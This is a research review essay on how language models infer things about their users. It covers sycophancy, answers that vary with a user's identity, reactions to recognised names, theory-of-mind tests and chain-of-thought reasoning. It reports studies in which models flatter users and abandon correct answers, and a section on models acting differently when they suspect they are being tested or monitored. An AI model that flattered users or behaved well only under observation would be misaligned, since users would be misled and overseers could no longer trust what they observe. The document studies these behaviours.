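Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should not. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes the early research. In 2023, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. In 2024, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that five assistants matched users' views, gave in to users on factual questions, and copied their mistakes. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites evidence that training on human feedback can make sycophancy worse.

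A model can agree with a stated opinion by repeating it, but to agree with an unstated one, it has to infer what the user probably believes from what it knows about them. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the two cases in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They gave 13 models short news items with evidence for both the left and the right, and asked for an opinion. The prompt contained either nothing about the user, a description of the user's political type, a first-person argument for one side, or both the description and the argument. Three models, two of them among the 13, scored each reply from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

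Models that moved more towards a stated argument did not reliably move more towards a user's presumed views. Some models were more sensitive to the argument and others to the description, which suggests that the two kinds of agreement come from partly different processes. When the prompt contained both, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. But the descriptions made the inference easy. For example, one described "Faith and Flag Conservatives", an older, Republican-aligned group whose views on air-quality rules are predictable.

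*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real chat histories instead. Over two weeks, 38 students at American colleges each asked a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini an average of 90 everyday questions. The researchers then gave five models requests for personal advice, with or without a participant's history, and had another model judge whether each reply pointed out any wrongdoing by the person asking. Adding a short memory profile of the participant increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the profile or the full history.

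Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable, and Gemini 9%, after an artificial conversation that did not belong to any participant. A long chat may therefore make a model more agreeable even if the chat reveals nothing about the user.

The political part of the study is better evidence of inference. Participants rated how well explanations of political topics reflected their own views, and how accurately the model had described those views. They rated GPT 4.1 Mini's description at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude's in 45%. The explanations moved towards participants' views only where the model could infer them accurately, by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. Implicit personalisation would produce this pattern, but so would repeating what participants had said, since those whose views were easiest to infer may have stated them during the two weeks.

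Agreeing with the user is sometimes appropriate, as when the tenant with the broken boiler is right about the law. *From Preference Data to Personalization* therefore labels each of a user's claims for validity, stakes and openness to debate before deciding whether a model should have corrected it.

### Worse answers for some users

Unequal treatment is more serious when it affects the accuracy of an answer or a decision about someone. In the best-known early study, published in *Nature* in 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models text in African American English or standard American English and asked about the speaker. According to Yan and colleagues, dialect alone led the models to assign speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs and harsher hypothetical sentences. Also in 2024, Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models gave fewer factual answers when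 a biography described the user as less educated, less proficient in English or from outside the United States, according to the 2026 paper by Neplenbroek and colleagues.

Manuel Tonneau and colleagues returned to dialect in 2026, this time with models advising a user. According to Weeber and colleagues, they found that dialect and explicit statements affected the answers more than names or past conversations did. Yet when they asked Llama 3.1 8B to infer the user's race, it mostly answered "White" unless the user had stated otherwise. Dialect can therefore change an answer even when the model would not name the group that speaks it if asked. Llama may have made an inference it did not report, or the wording may have affected the answer directly.

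Steering is a more controlled way to test how what a model infers about its user affects its answers. *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* steered Llama-2-13B-Chat using directions that Chen and colleagues had found in the model. In 1,000 school-level arithmetic problems, Llama gave the right answer and the user insisted on a wrong one without giving a reason. In a follow-up, Llama was wrong and the user was right.

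| Llama's representation of the user | Gave up its correct answer | Accepted a correct correction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered towards educated | 97% | 99.5% | 2.5 points |
| Not steered | 62% | 86% | 24 points |
| Steered towards uneducated | 39% | 64% | 25 points |

A push of the same size in a random direction had no effect. The last column shows how much Llama's response depended on whether the user was right. Llama gave way to users it represented as educated almost regardless of whether they were right. It was better at resisting the errors of users it represented as uneducated, but it also rejected 36% of their valid corrections.

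One reader defended this behaviour, arguing that a coding assistant ought to defer more to a good programmer than to a novice. Bayes' rule supports this argument in some cases. Suppose a model's answers are wrong 30% of the time. If expert users dispute 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, an answer that an expert disputes is wrong with probability 0.24/(0.24 + 0.035) ≈ 0.87. If novices dispute 40% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, an answer that a novice disputes is wrong with probability 0.12/(0.12 + 0.14) ≈ 0.46.

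This justifies deferring to an expert when the model has no better way to find out. But the model can check arithmetic by redoing the sum, and then the user's education is irrelevant. Llama-2 evidently didn't redo it, because its replies were shortest in the condition where it deferred to the user most often. Llama-2 dates from 2023, and one reader reported that Claude Opus 5 responds to the same challenge by checking its work. The experiment still clearly shows a represented trait changing an answer that should not depend on it, though the direction may represent an educated style of writing as much as education itself.

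### Users whom the model recognises

Some users are people the model has read about. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether this matters by giving Claude the identities of 280 people through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which includes the account holder's email address in the model's context. They also supplied each person's name and a short professional background. The group consisted of 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 invented members of the public. The model only had to connect a name with what it had learned about that person, not identify anyone from their style.

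Each identity came with the same tasks, none of which depended on who was asking. In one, Claude chose what to do in a dilemma and stated how confident it was that it would act that way. In others, it estimated its chance of solving a hard problem, graded an answer, or responded to a request that might be harmful. With well-known people in AI, Claude was slightly less confident in the dilemmas (by 1.4 percentage points) and gave slightly lower grades (by 0.11 points out of 10) than with members of the public. The shifts were smaller but in the same direction for the invented colleagues, so the employer explains only part of the effect.

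The effects for certain people are much larger than the averages. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in the dilemmas fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests with suspicion. Claude treated Emily Bender, co-author of the octopus argument, with suspicion 14 points more often than it did the average member of the public. Zhong and colleagues emphasise that these results describe how models respond to a name and are not evidence about the person.

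They repeated the test of confidence and grading with Askell's name on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of them, and the drop was significant in 16. But the people who produce the largest shifts vary between models. In a full test of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect and Askell came 45th. Nobody has yet identified the cause, and it is hard to see why any company would train for this deliberately.

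In the main experiment, the models rarely mentioned the user in their written reasoning. A separate model found an explicit reference to the user's identity in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%), although it could read only summaries of Claude Sonnet's reasoning. In the tests with Askell's name, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user in 30% of its reasoning traces and GLM-4.6 in 64%. The newest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%, but their answers still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

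### Prompts written by testers

Researchers often write safety tests as someone else, such as a food-bank manager with an urgent dilemma. If a model works out that the manager is really a tester, it has inferred both who wrote the prompt and what the writer wants, which is to observe the model's behaviour.

OpenAI distinguishes two ways this could matter. In "alignment evaluation awareness", a model behaves better because it knows its alignment is being tested, which requires a conclusion about who wrote the prompt or why. "Metagaming" is broader and doesn't require such a conclusion. For example, a model that follows instructions because a monitor might catch a violation is metagaming, even if it has not considered whether the prompt is a test.

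Zhong and colleagues also counted how often models mentioned being tested. In their main experiment, Claude did so in 1.5% of trials, rising to 4% when it estimated its chance of solving problems from a well-known benchmark. In the comparison of models, the rate was 31% for GLM-4.6, 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, and below 3% for the newest GPT and Claude models. A model with a low rate could be failing to recognise tests, or recognising them without writing that down.

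In another experiment, the researchers invented 32 employees of AI companies and changed only their job descriptions. When the job was testing Claude for misaligned behaviour, Claude's confidence in the dilemmas fell, as it had for well-known researchers. But here Claude often gave the reason, and for some of the invented employees it discussed the possibility of a test in 48% of its responses. Switching off its reasoning weakened the effect of the job description much more than it had weakened the effect of famous names. Claude's caution towards the invented testers therefore seems to have depended more on written reasoning than its response to famous names did.

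### Estimating a user's age

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would estimate whether an account probably belonged to someone under 18 and, if so, restrict content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. The company said the estimate draws on the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active and how they use the service over time. Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age with a selfie.

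Unlike in the film example, a separate system makes the estimate from a whole account, the company has announced that it does so, and users can correct a mistake. An adult mistaken for a child loses access until they verify their age, while a child mistaken for an adult might see harmful material. That difference is a reason to act on a fairly low probability that the user is a child, and OpenAI applies the stricter setting when it is unsure. The same reasoning would not justify lowering someone's recommended salary on a weak guess about their background.

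### Whether users should want this

Good communication normally includes fitting an answer to its reader, and few people would want to describe themselves before every question. Yan and colleagues accept that suggesting suitable films for a child may be helpful or protective, so removing the direction for age could do harm as well as good.

Neplenbroek and colleagues (2025) agree that implicit personalisation can benefit users, but argue that it should not rest on stereotypes alone. They want chatbots to disclose when they have inferred something about a user and to let the user decide how the inference affects the answers. A man who likes designing clothes can't correct a model's inference that he is a woman if he doesn't know about it.

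A model can often avoid this problem by stating its assumption. The tenant who wrote "flat" probably lives in Britain, and an answer that begins "If you rent in England" uses that inference while letting a tenant in Glasgow or Sydney correct it. This works less well for race or income, because stating the guess could insult the user, which is also a reason to doubt that the guess should have affected the answer.

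For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that draws conclusions about people from their exported ChatGPT histories, and 18 regular users judged 215 conclusions about themselves. A request for help with a sick note, for example, might lead to conclusions about the writer's health and relationship with their manager. The participants reacted with curiosity and interest more than distress, although most found at least one conclusion that made them uncomfortable. Some of these conclusions were wrong or distorted, while others were accurate but the participant did not want the system to have that information or thought it not worth having.

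Participants objected much less to the chatbot's company using such conclusions than to advertisers or outside apps using them. The sample is small, and people willing to share their chat history for a study may worry less about privacy than others do. The conclusions came from the researchers' tool, so the study measures reactions to what a model could infer, not to what ChatGPT had inferred.

Outsiders can also infer what is in a stored user model from an AI agent's behavior. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) considered agents that deal with other people on a user's behalf. If a colleague asks such an agent to suggest a restaurant without mentioning diet, a list of vegetarian places suggests that the user is vegetarian. If the agent also chooses vegetarian catering for a meeting, the evidence is much stronger. By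 comparing choices across ordinary requests like these, Li and colleagues recovered private information from three commercial memory services and a personal agent without seeing any stored records. Much of the information was still recoverable when the agent's replies were filtered individually. Stricter controls that considered earlier requests reduced the leak but made the agent worse at serving its user.

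## Whether models reason consistently about beliefs and intentions

Researchers seldom know what a real user believes, so they can't easily check a model's conclusions about that user's mind. Many tests of how models reason about beliefs therefore use short stories that specify what each invented character has seen. These tests are most often versions of a single task.

### The false-belief task

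David and Marta buy wine for a party. David stores it in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge to cool it. David comes home and wants to put the wine out. Where will he look?

David was away when Marta moved the wine from the garage to the fridge, so he will look for it in the garage. Someone who says he will look in the fridge has reported where the wine is instead of where David believes it is. In a second version, David watches Marta move the wine, so the right answer is the fridge. Researchers need both versions because a program that always named the first location would pass the version where David is away.

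Psychologists devised the task for children in the 1980s. To give it to a language model, researchers can stop the text at "David thinks the wine is in the" and compare the probabilities of the two places. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used this story and computed

log₂ [p(garage) / p(fridge)].

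If a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "garage" and 0.10 to "fridge", the result is log₂(0.30/0.10) = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58. A positive result means the model predicts that David has the old location in mind.

### The early dispute

In a study that first appeared in 2023, Michal Kosinski gave such stories to 11 language models. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-old children do (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*). Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in the models, or the classic tasks do not measure it in people.

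Tomer Ullman replied the same year by making small changes to the stories. In one original, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would believe it contained chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, models still predicted that Sam would believe the label. As the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, these stories and their answers are all over the internet, so the models might have learned the plot from their training data.

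But people also did worse on the altered stories, though still better than the models. An error about the transparent bag may come from misunderstanding transparency rather than belief. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that many of the errors have this kind of cause.

Later researchers searched for difficult stories automatically. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that on stories Melanie Sclar and colleagues selected this way in 2025, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% and Llama-3.1-70B's to zero. These figures show that the ability is fragile, but they do not measure typical performance, because the researchers chose stories to make models fail.

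### Forty-one models and 613 people

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models from five families. They used 12 plots, including the one about the wine, and varied four things in each:

- whether the character saw the object move
- whether the last sentence mentioned a belief ("David thinks the wine is in the") or only an action ("David goes to get the wine from the")
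- which of the two places the text mentioned first
- which of the two places it mentioned last.

This gave 192 passages (12 × 2⁴). In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities depended reliably on what the character had seen. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The 613 people in the comparison, who read one passage each, were right 82.7% of the time. A model with ten times as many weights was about 8 percentage points more accurate on average.

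Trott and colleagues also used each model's probabilities as a measure of the statistics of language, to test how much of people's performance those statistics could explain. The best model accounted for 26% of the variation between passages in people's answers (R² = 0.26). For all 41 models, whether the character had seen the move still helped predict people's answers after controlling for the model's probabilities.

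The study doesn't show that 26% of human performance comes from word statistics and 74% from something else. The sample left out the most capable closed models, which might account for more. The method also counts anything a model learns from text as language statistics, even if the model learned a way of tracking David's beliefs. So the study puts a limit on how much these models learned from text, but doesn't establish how they produce their correct answers.

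Both people and models were more likely to choose the old location after "David thinks" than after a sentence about what David did. The size of the effect in people was near the middle of the range for the models. Trott and colleagues suggest that writers often use "thinks" for beliefs that are doubtful or false, so a model could learn the association from word patterns.

Rivière and colleagues looked more closely at OLMo 2 13B, one of the best performers. They replaced David with Marta in the last sentence. Marta moved the wine herself, so she always knows where it is. But after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the base model favoured the garage. It favoured the garage more strongly when David had a false belief, even though the question wasn't about him. The model was good at identifying who had moved the wine to the fridge, but poor at identifying who had put it in the garage. Its correct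 answers about David therefore did not come from a coherent record of who had done and seen what.

During pre-training, this model learned to report where an object was before it learned to report where a character believed it was. When David's belief was false and the last sentence mentioned only his action, the base model scored below chance. Chat training considerably improved its score in that condition. At least for this model, next-token prediction on ordinary text did not fully produce the ability.

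### How a model looks up a belief

A model that answers correctly must somehow keep one character's knowledge separate from another's. In 2025, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, investigated how Llama-3-70B-Instruct does this. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Both containers are opaque. Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, Llama answers "coffee", and the researchers traced the answer through four steps:

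1. As it reads, Llama labels each item by its order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first object and the cup the second, and beer is the first content and coffee the second.
2. At the word "coffee", Llama stores the labels for Carla and the cup next to the label for the coffee, which binds the three together.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, Llama copies their labels to the end of the prompt. Attention finds the matching labels at "coffee" and brings back the label "second content".
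4. Llama uses that label in another search, which brings back the word "coffee" itself.

Prakash and colleagues call each of these searches a lookback. It relies on two copies of the same label. The model stores one copy, the address, with the information and places the other, the pointer, where it will need the information later. This arrangement suits Llama, which processes text from left to right and so has no access to the question while processing the story.

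The correct answer to what Carla believes the *bottle* contains is "unknown", because she did not see Bob fill it. Adding the sentence "Carla can observe Bob's actions" changes the correct answer to "beer". Llama creates a label for this sentence, and another lookback uses that label to add what Bob knows to what Carla knows. The researchers suspect this lookback retrieves Bob's ordering label but could not confirm it.

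To test their account, the researchers ran Llama on the same story with Carla's sentence first, then copied the activations for "beer" and "coffee" from that run into the original one. This kept the words the same but swapped their ordering labels. Llama's answer about Carla's cup changed from "coffee" to "beer", as the account predicts, most reliably when the researchers made the change between layers 33 and 38.

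This works for arbitrary combinations of people, containers and drinks, so it is more than an association between neighbouring words. But the stories contain only two characters and state outright who can see whom. The labels also record who filled what, which a model could need for questions unrelated to belief.

Sahin and colleagues tested whether models use the same internal mechanisms outside stories about mental states. In one task, a photographer takes a picture of a food truck, which then moves to another street, so the photograph shows its old location. In another, a line of Python code either copies a list, so the copy keeps the old values when the original changes, or gives the same list a second name, so the change appears under both names. They replaced the output of each attention head in Qwen2.5-14B on one prompt with its output on a matching prompt and measured how much the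 answer changed.

One group of attention heads responded to whether a belief, photograph or variable differed from the current state of things, and a later group retrieved the answer. The heads' effects on detecting false beliefs correlated strongly with their effects on detecting outdated variables (r = 0.90) and somewhat less with their effects on detecting outdated photographs (r = 0.76). When the researchers steered the first group along a direction computed from photographs, answers about beliefs shifted 111% as much as they did with a direction computed from beliefs. With a direction computed from code, they shifted 75% as much. The belief direction transferred less well to code, where it had only 36% of the code direction's effect.

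*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) used stories that defeat shortcuts such as repeating the most recent location. In these stories, a character's belief about another character's belief also reused the slot for simple beliefs. Human brains seem to be more specialised, since one region responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Still, using the same mechanism for beliefs and photographs doesn't make a model's answer about someone's belief a trick, because a false belief is, among other things, a record that no longer matches the world. But unlike a photograph, a person also has desires and acts on what they believe.

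### From a belief to an action

Knowing what someone believes is useful mainly because it helps predict what they will do. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed carton of spoiled milk. A model might correctly answer that the shopper doesn't know the milk is spoiled, but then predict that the shopper will put the carton back.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found a large gap between identifying what characters know and predicting what they will do. On one set of stories, Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on the first task but only 28.9% on the second. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%, so the model was systematically choosing the wrong action. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised the score to 63.2%, so it could make some use of the belief but often didn't do so unprompted. The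 three models in the study were small, with at most 20 billion weights, and the gap varied a great deal between them.

False beliefs are also harder for newer models to work with. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could act to give someone a particular belief. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success were about a sixth as high when the belief was false as when it was true. If it succeeded 80% of the time with true beliefs, for example, it would succeed about 40% of the time with false ones. People found the false beliefs harder too.

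### Running a prediction backwards

A theory of mind works in both directions. Someone who knows that John likes oranges and believes there are some in the basket can predict that he will go to the basket. Someone who sees him go there can infer that he probably likes oranges. On a leading account in cognitive science, both conclusions come from a single model of how mental states cause actions. Inference runs that model backwards with Bayes' rule:

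p(mental state | action) ∝ p(action | mental state) × p(mental state).

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) checked whether a language model's predictions of actions from mental states agree with its inferences of mental states from actions. The model can pass this test without reasoning as people do. For example, it could expect people to walk towards fruit they dislike, as long as it also inferred from the walk that they disliked the fruit.

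In the main task, John stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. John has a belief, possibly false, about what each one holds, and he likes at least one of the fruits. Nine possible pairs of contents, nine pairs of beliefs and three sets of likes make 243 situations. The researchers described each situation to GPT-4o, asked which container John would choose, and recorded the probabilities of "box" and "basket". In separate queries, they told GPT-4o which container John had chosen and asked what he liked, what he believed, or both. No query included GPT-4o's earlier answers.

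Suppose John believes there are only apples in the box and only oranges in the basket, and he walks to the basket. The numbers below are invented. The second column shows the probability a model assigned to this walk for each set of likes, and the third shows the result of applying Bayes' rule with all three sets equally likely beforehand. The last column shows an inconsistent model's answers when asked directly what John likes.

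| What John likes | Predicted chance that he goes to the basket | What the prediction implies after he does | Direct answer from an inconsistent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fruits | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Only apples | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Only oranges | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

For "only oranges", the calculation is (1/3 × 0.85) / (1/3 × 0.10 + 1/3 × 0.05 + 1/3 × 0.85) = 0.85. This model assigns a very low probability to someone who likes both fruits walking to the basket. But when John does so, it assigns a high probability to his liking both. Each answer might sound sensible, but the two fit the same view of how John makes decisions only if the model initially assigned a high probability to people liking both fruits.

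GPT-4o predicted John's actions well. Its choices matched those of a rule-based model of human reasoning in 87% of situations, according to an earlier version of the paper (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2025). Always choosing the nearby box would have matched GPT-4o's choices in only 74% of situations, so it was not simply picking the nearby one.

The researchers then changed the setting but kept the logic. In the new setting, Alex is at a film festival and can choose between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. The films replace the containers, action and romance replace the fruits, and the wait replaces the walk. GPT-4o's agreement with the rule-based model fell to 60%. A reasoner with one general theory should give matching answers in both settings. The correlation between GPT-4o's answers in the two settings was 0.78 for beliefs, but only 0.48 for actions, 0.39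 for beliefs and desires together, and 0.18 for desires alone.

Muchovej and colleagues used two measures of agreement between prediction and inference. The strict measure is the correlation between GPT-4o's direct answers and the answers calculated from its predictions using Bayes' rule. The lenient measure is whether GPT-4o would predict the observed action from the mental state it inferred, a test that many different mental states can pass.

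| What GPT-4o inferred | Fruit, strict | Fruit, lenient | Films, strict | Films, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | no positive correlation | 78% | 0.03 | 81% |
| Desires | no positive correlation | 58% | 0.57 | 83% |
| Both together | no positive correlation | 56% | 0.13 | 89% |

Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025) report the correlations in *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, which is also an early version. They conclude that GPT-4o's predictions of actions are unrelated to its inferences about mental states.

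The evidence supports this for the fruit task. The bottom row covers 18 questions in each setting, and each situation appears once with each action, so random guesses would pass the lenient check half the time. GPT-4o passed on 10 of the 18 questions with fruit, which is no better than guessing. But it passed on 16 of the 18 with films, where its inferences about desires also correlated moderately with its predictions, so "unrelated" is too strong for that setting.

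### How far the mismatch can be trusted

The strict measure may make GPT-4o look less consistent than it is, because some actions reveal almost nothing about a person. If John believes that the box contains both fruits, he will take fruit from it whichever of them he likes, so Bayes' rule leaves all three sets of likes about equally probable. In such a case, GPT-4o's direct answer can hardly confirm or contradict its prediction.

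The formulas in the 2025 version also treat every possible belief as equally likely before John acts. But the prompt states what the containers really hold, and a reader might reasonably presume that John's beliefs are true. If GPT-4o presumed this in both settings, its answers about beliefs would match across settings but not fit the formula, as the researchers found. This explains the results for desires less well, because a fixed presumption about what people like would weaken the correlation but shouldn't remove it.

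The two tasks also differed in wording. In the 2025 prompts, the question about fruit was which container John *would* take fruit from, while the question about films was which screening Alex *should* go to. Someone who knows that Alex is wrong about the programme might predict that he will choose one film but advise him to see the other. The difference in wording could explain some of the drop from 87% to 60%, though not the mismatch within the fruit task.

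GPT-4o is also an old model. The researchers used its May 2024 version and took its answers from its token probabilities, without letting it reason first. They expect similar results from other models, but models that write out their reasoning could make their answers consistent by predicting the action under each possible desire before choosing one. Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning brought models' posteriors much closer to those given by Bayes' rule on problems that stated the probabilities.

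Developers can also build the consistency in. The robot controller in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) has a language model predict what a person would do under each possible goal, then compare these predictions with what the person did, so its estimate of the goal depends on its predictions. A plain language model has no such requirement, because its training loss measures how well it continues descriptions of minds and descriptions of actions, but not whether those continuations are consistent with each other.

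### Matching people's answers or their computation

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue that much of the disagreement comes from two definitions of theory of mind. One requires only that a model give the answers people give, while the other requires that it also reach them by the computation people use. They compare merely matching people's answers to looking up products in a table instead of multiplying, much as Block's imaginary machine looks up its replies. Developers can add an entry whenever someone finds a gap, which raises the score without changing the method.

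Kosinski's results count as success on the first definition. Ullman's altered stories test the second, since a model that tracks what Sam can see should account for the bag being transparent. Both sets of results can be correct. A model can also answer a single story correctly without tracking beliefs. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there.

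Hu, Sosa and Ullman prefer the second definition, because no test can cover every social situation. But psychologists disagree about what people compute. People may use a theory of behaviour to work backwards from actions to mental states, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or infer mental states directly from visible signs. Muchovej and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing whether GPT-4o agrees with itself, but they still assume that a theory of mind is a single causal model used in both directions. Their standard for human reasoning was a set of rules, so the results don't show how consistent people would be on the same questions.

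### From characters to the writer of a prompt

A false-belief story gives a model most of what it needs to work out what a character believes, including who was in the room, who moved an object and who came back later. When a tenant asks whether they have to pay for a broken boiler, the model has almost none of this information and has to start from the tenant's choice of words and their decision to ask.

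In the story about the wine, the model is told what David experienced and predicts what he will think or do. With a prompt, it also has to reason in the opposite direction, from the message someone wrote to their beliefs and wishes. If GPT-4o's predictions really are inconsistent with its inferences, its success with David is weak evidence that it can understand the tenant.

Story puzzles still test abilities needed to model a user, although tracking characters doesn't require a model of the writer. Lookbacks show that a network can store what one character knows separately from what another knows. A model that confuses David's knowledge with Marta's may also confuse what a user knows with what it has read elsewhere in the prompt.

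The scores are also harder to interpret because a model may be responding to what the story's writer seems to intend. Hu, Sosa and Ullman imagine adding to the story of the transparent bag that Sam "cannot smell what is in the bag". This would be unremarkable if someone acted the scene out, but a reader may wonder why the writer mentioned it and conclude that Sam will have to rely on the label. A wrong answer about Sam could then come from a reasonable guess about the writer's intentions. The effect of "thinks" could have the same explanation, since people rarely write "David thinks the wine is in the fridge" if there is no doubt about it. A learned association between words would also explain the effect, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

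Researchers could apply the consistency test to the writer of a prompt. They might ask a model how likely a tenant is to end a message with "Is that right?" if the tenant doubts the landlord's claim, and how likely if the tenant accepts it. If the answers are 0.6 and 0.2, and the two kinds of tenant are equally common, the probability that the writer of such a message doubts the landlord is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. In a separate conversation, the model would read the message and estimate this probability itself. Agreement over many messages would suggest that the model uses the same estimates when it predicts a message from a belief and when it infers a belief from a message. The researchers would have to ask the tenants what they believed to find out whether those estimates are accurate.

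## Whether correct answers and stated reasons show that a model reasons

Even if a model passed that consistency test and the tenants confirmed its estimates, a sceptic could say that it had matched patterns from its training data without reasoning about anyone. People who disagree usually point to the hard problems that models now solve, or to the pages of apparent reasoning they write before answering.

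### What a chain of thought adds

A transformer computes each token it writes in a fixed number of layers, such as 100. A longer prompt adds computation, but the extra computation runs in parallel, so it doesn't allow a longer sequence of steps that build on one another. Suppose a landlord keeps three keys on three hooks and swaps two of them 500 times. The obvious way to find the front-door key is to follow the swaps in order, but a model with 100 layers can't do 500 steps in sequence before writing the next token. There are shortcuts for this puzzle, but probably not for every problem of its kind.

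With a chain of thought, the model can write down where the key is after each swap and read that note before dealing with the next one. Every written token carries a result from the top of the network back to the bottom. After T such tokens, the answer can depend on a sequence of up to

L × (T + 1)

layers, where L is the number of layers in the network. For 100 layers and 500 tokens, that is 50,100. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that an idealised transformer that writes a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Without written steps, it can solve only problems that break up into parts for computing side by side.

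The theorem is about what written steps make possible, and a trained model may use the extra tokens differently. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2024 study, in which Merrill also took part, where strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. Because the dots are identical, they can't carry a result forward, but they give the network more places to compute.

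### Brittle answers in 2024 and 2025

In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple built a test called GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 school word problems into templates, so that they could change the names and numbers but keep the method. Most models scored lower on the new versions, though the best ones lost very little. Adding irrelevant remarks lowered scores much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

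Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data. The models may also have learned that people who write school problems seldom mention a number that the solution doesn't use. A reader who wonders why the problem mentions the small kiwis might wrongly infer that its author meant them to be subtracted.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on puzzles that can be lengthened without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves and 15 disks need 32,767. The researchers compared models that write long chains of thought, such as DeepSeek-R1, with matching models that answer directly. The direct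 models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain length, both kinds failed completely. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argues that the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle measures how much mechanical execution it requires, not how difficult it is. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete 255 moves without error 77% of the time, 1,023 moves (10 disks) 36% of the time, and 32,767 moves practically never. When asked instead for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always wrote a correct one. But that program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have recalled it.

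Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles also had no solution, because the rules make it impossible to get six or more pairs of people across in a boat that holds three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) removed the impossible cases, and models then solved crossings with more than 100 pairs. The models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks.

Random slips don't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got longer. Petty et al. (2026) found similar drops in effort on hard tasks, and the models that cut back had switched from carrying out an algorithm to guessing. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem.

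In another 2025 study, Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University trained toy models whose accuracy fell when a problem needed a slightly longer chain of steps than those in the training data. They also quoted a chatbot that worked out a leap year correctly and then contradicted itself in the next sentence. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* reports that GPT-5 Thinking answered the same question easily. The blogger Goedecke objects to drawing conclusions about large models from toy ones, partly because reasoning probably requires language, which the toy models didn't have.

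### A proof of an open conjecture

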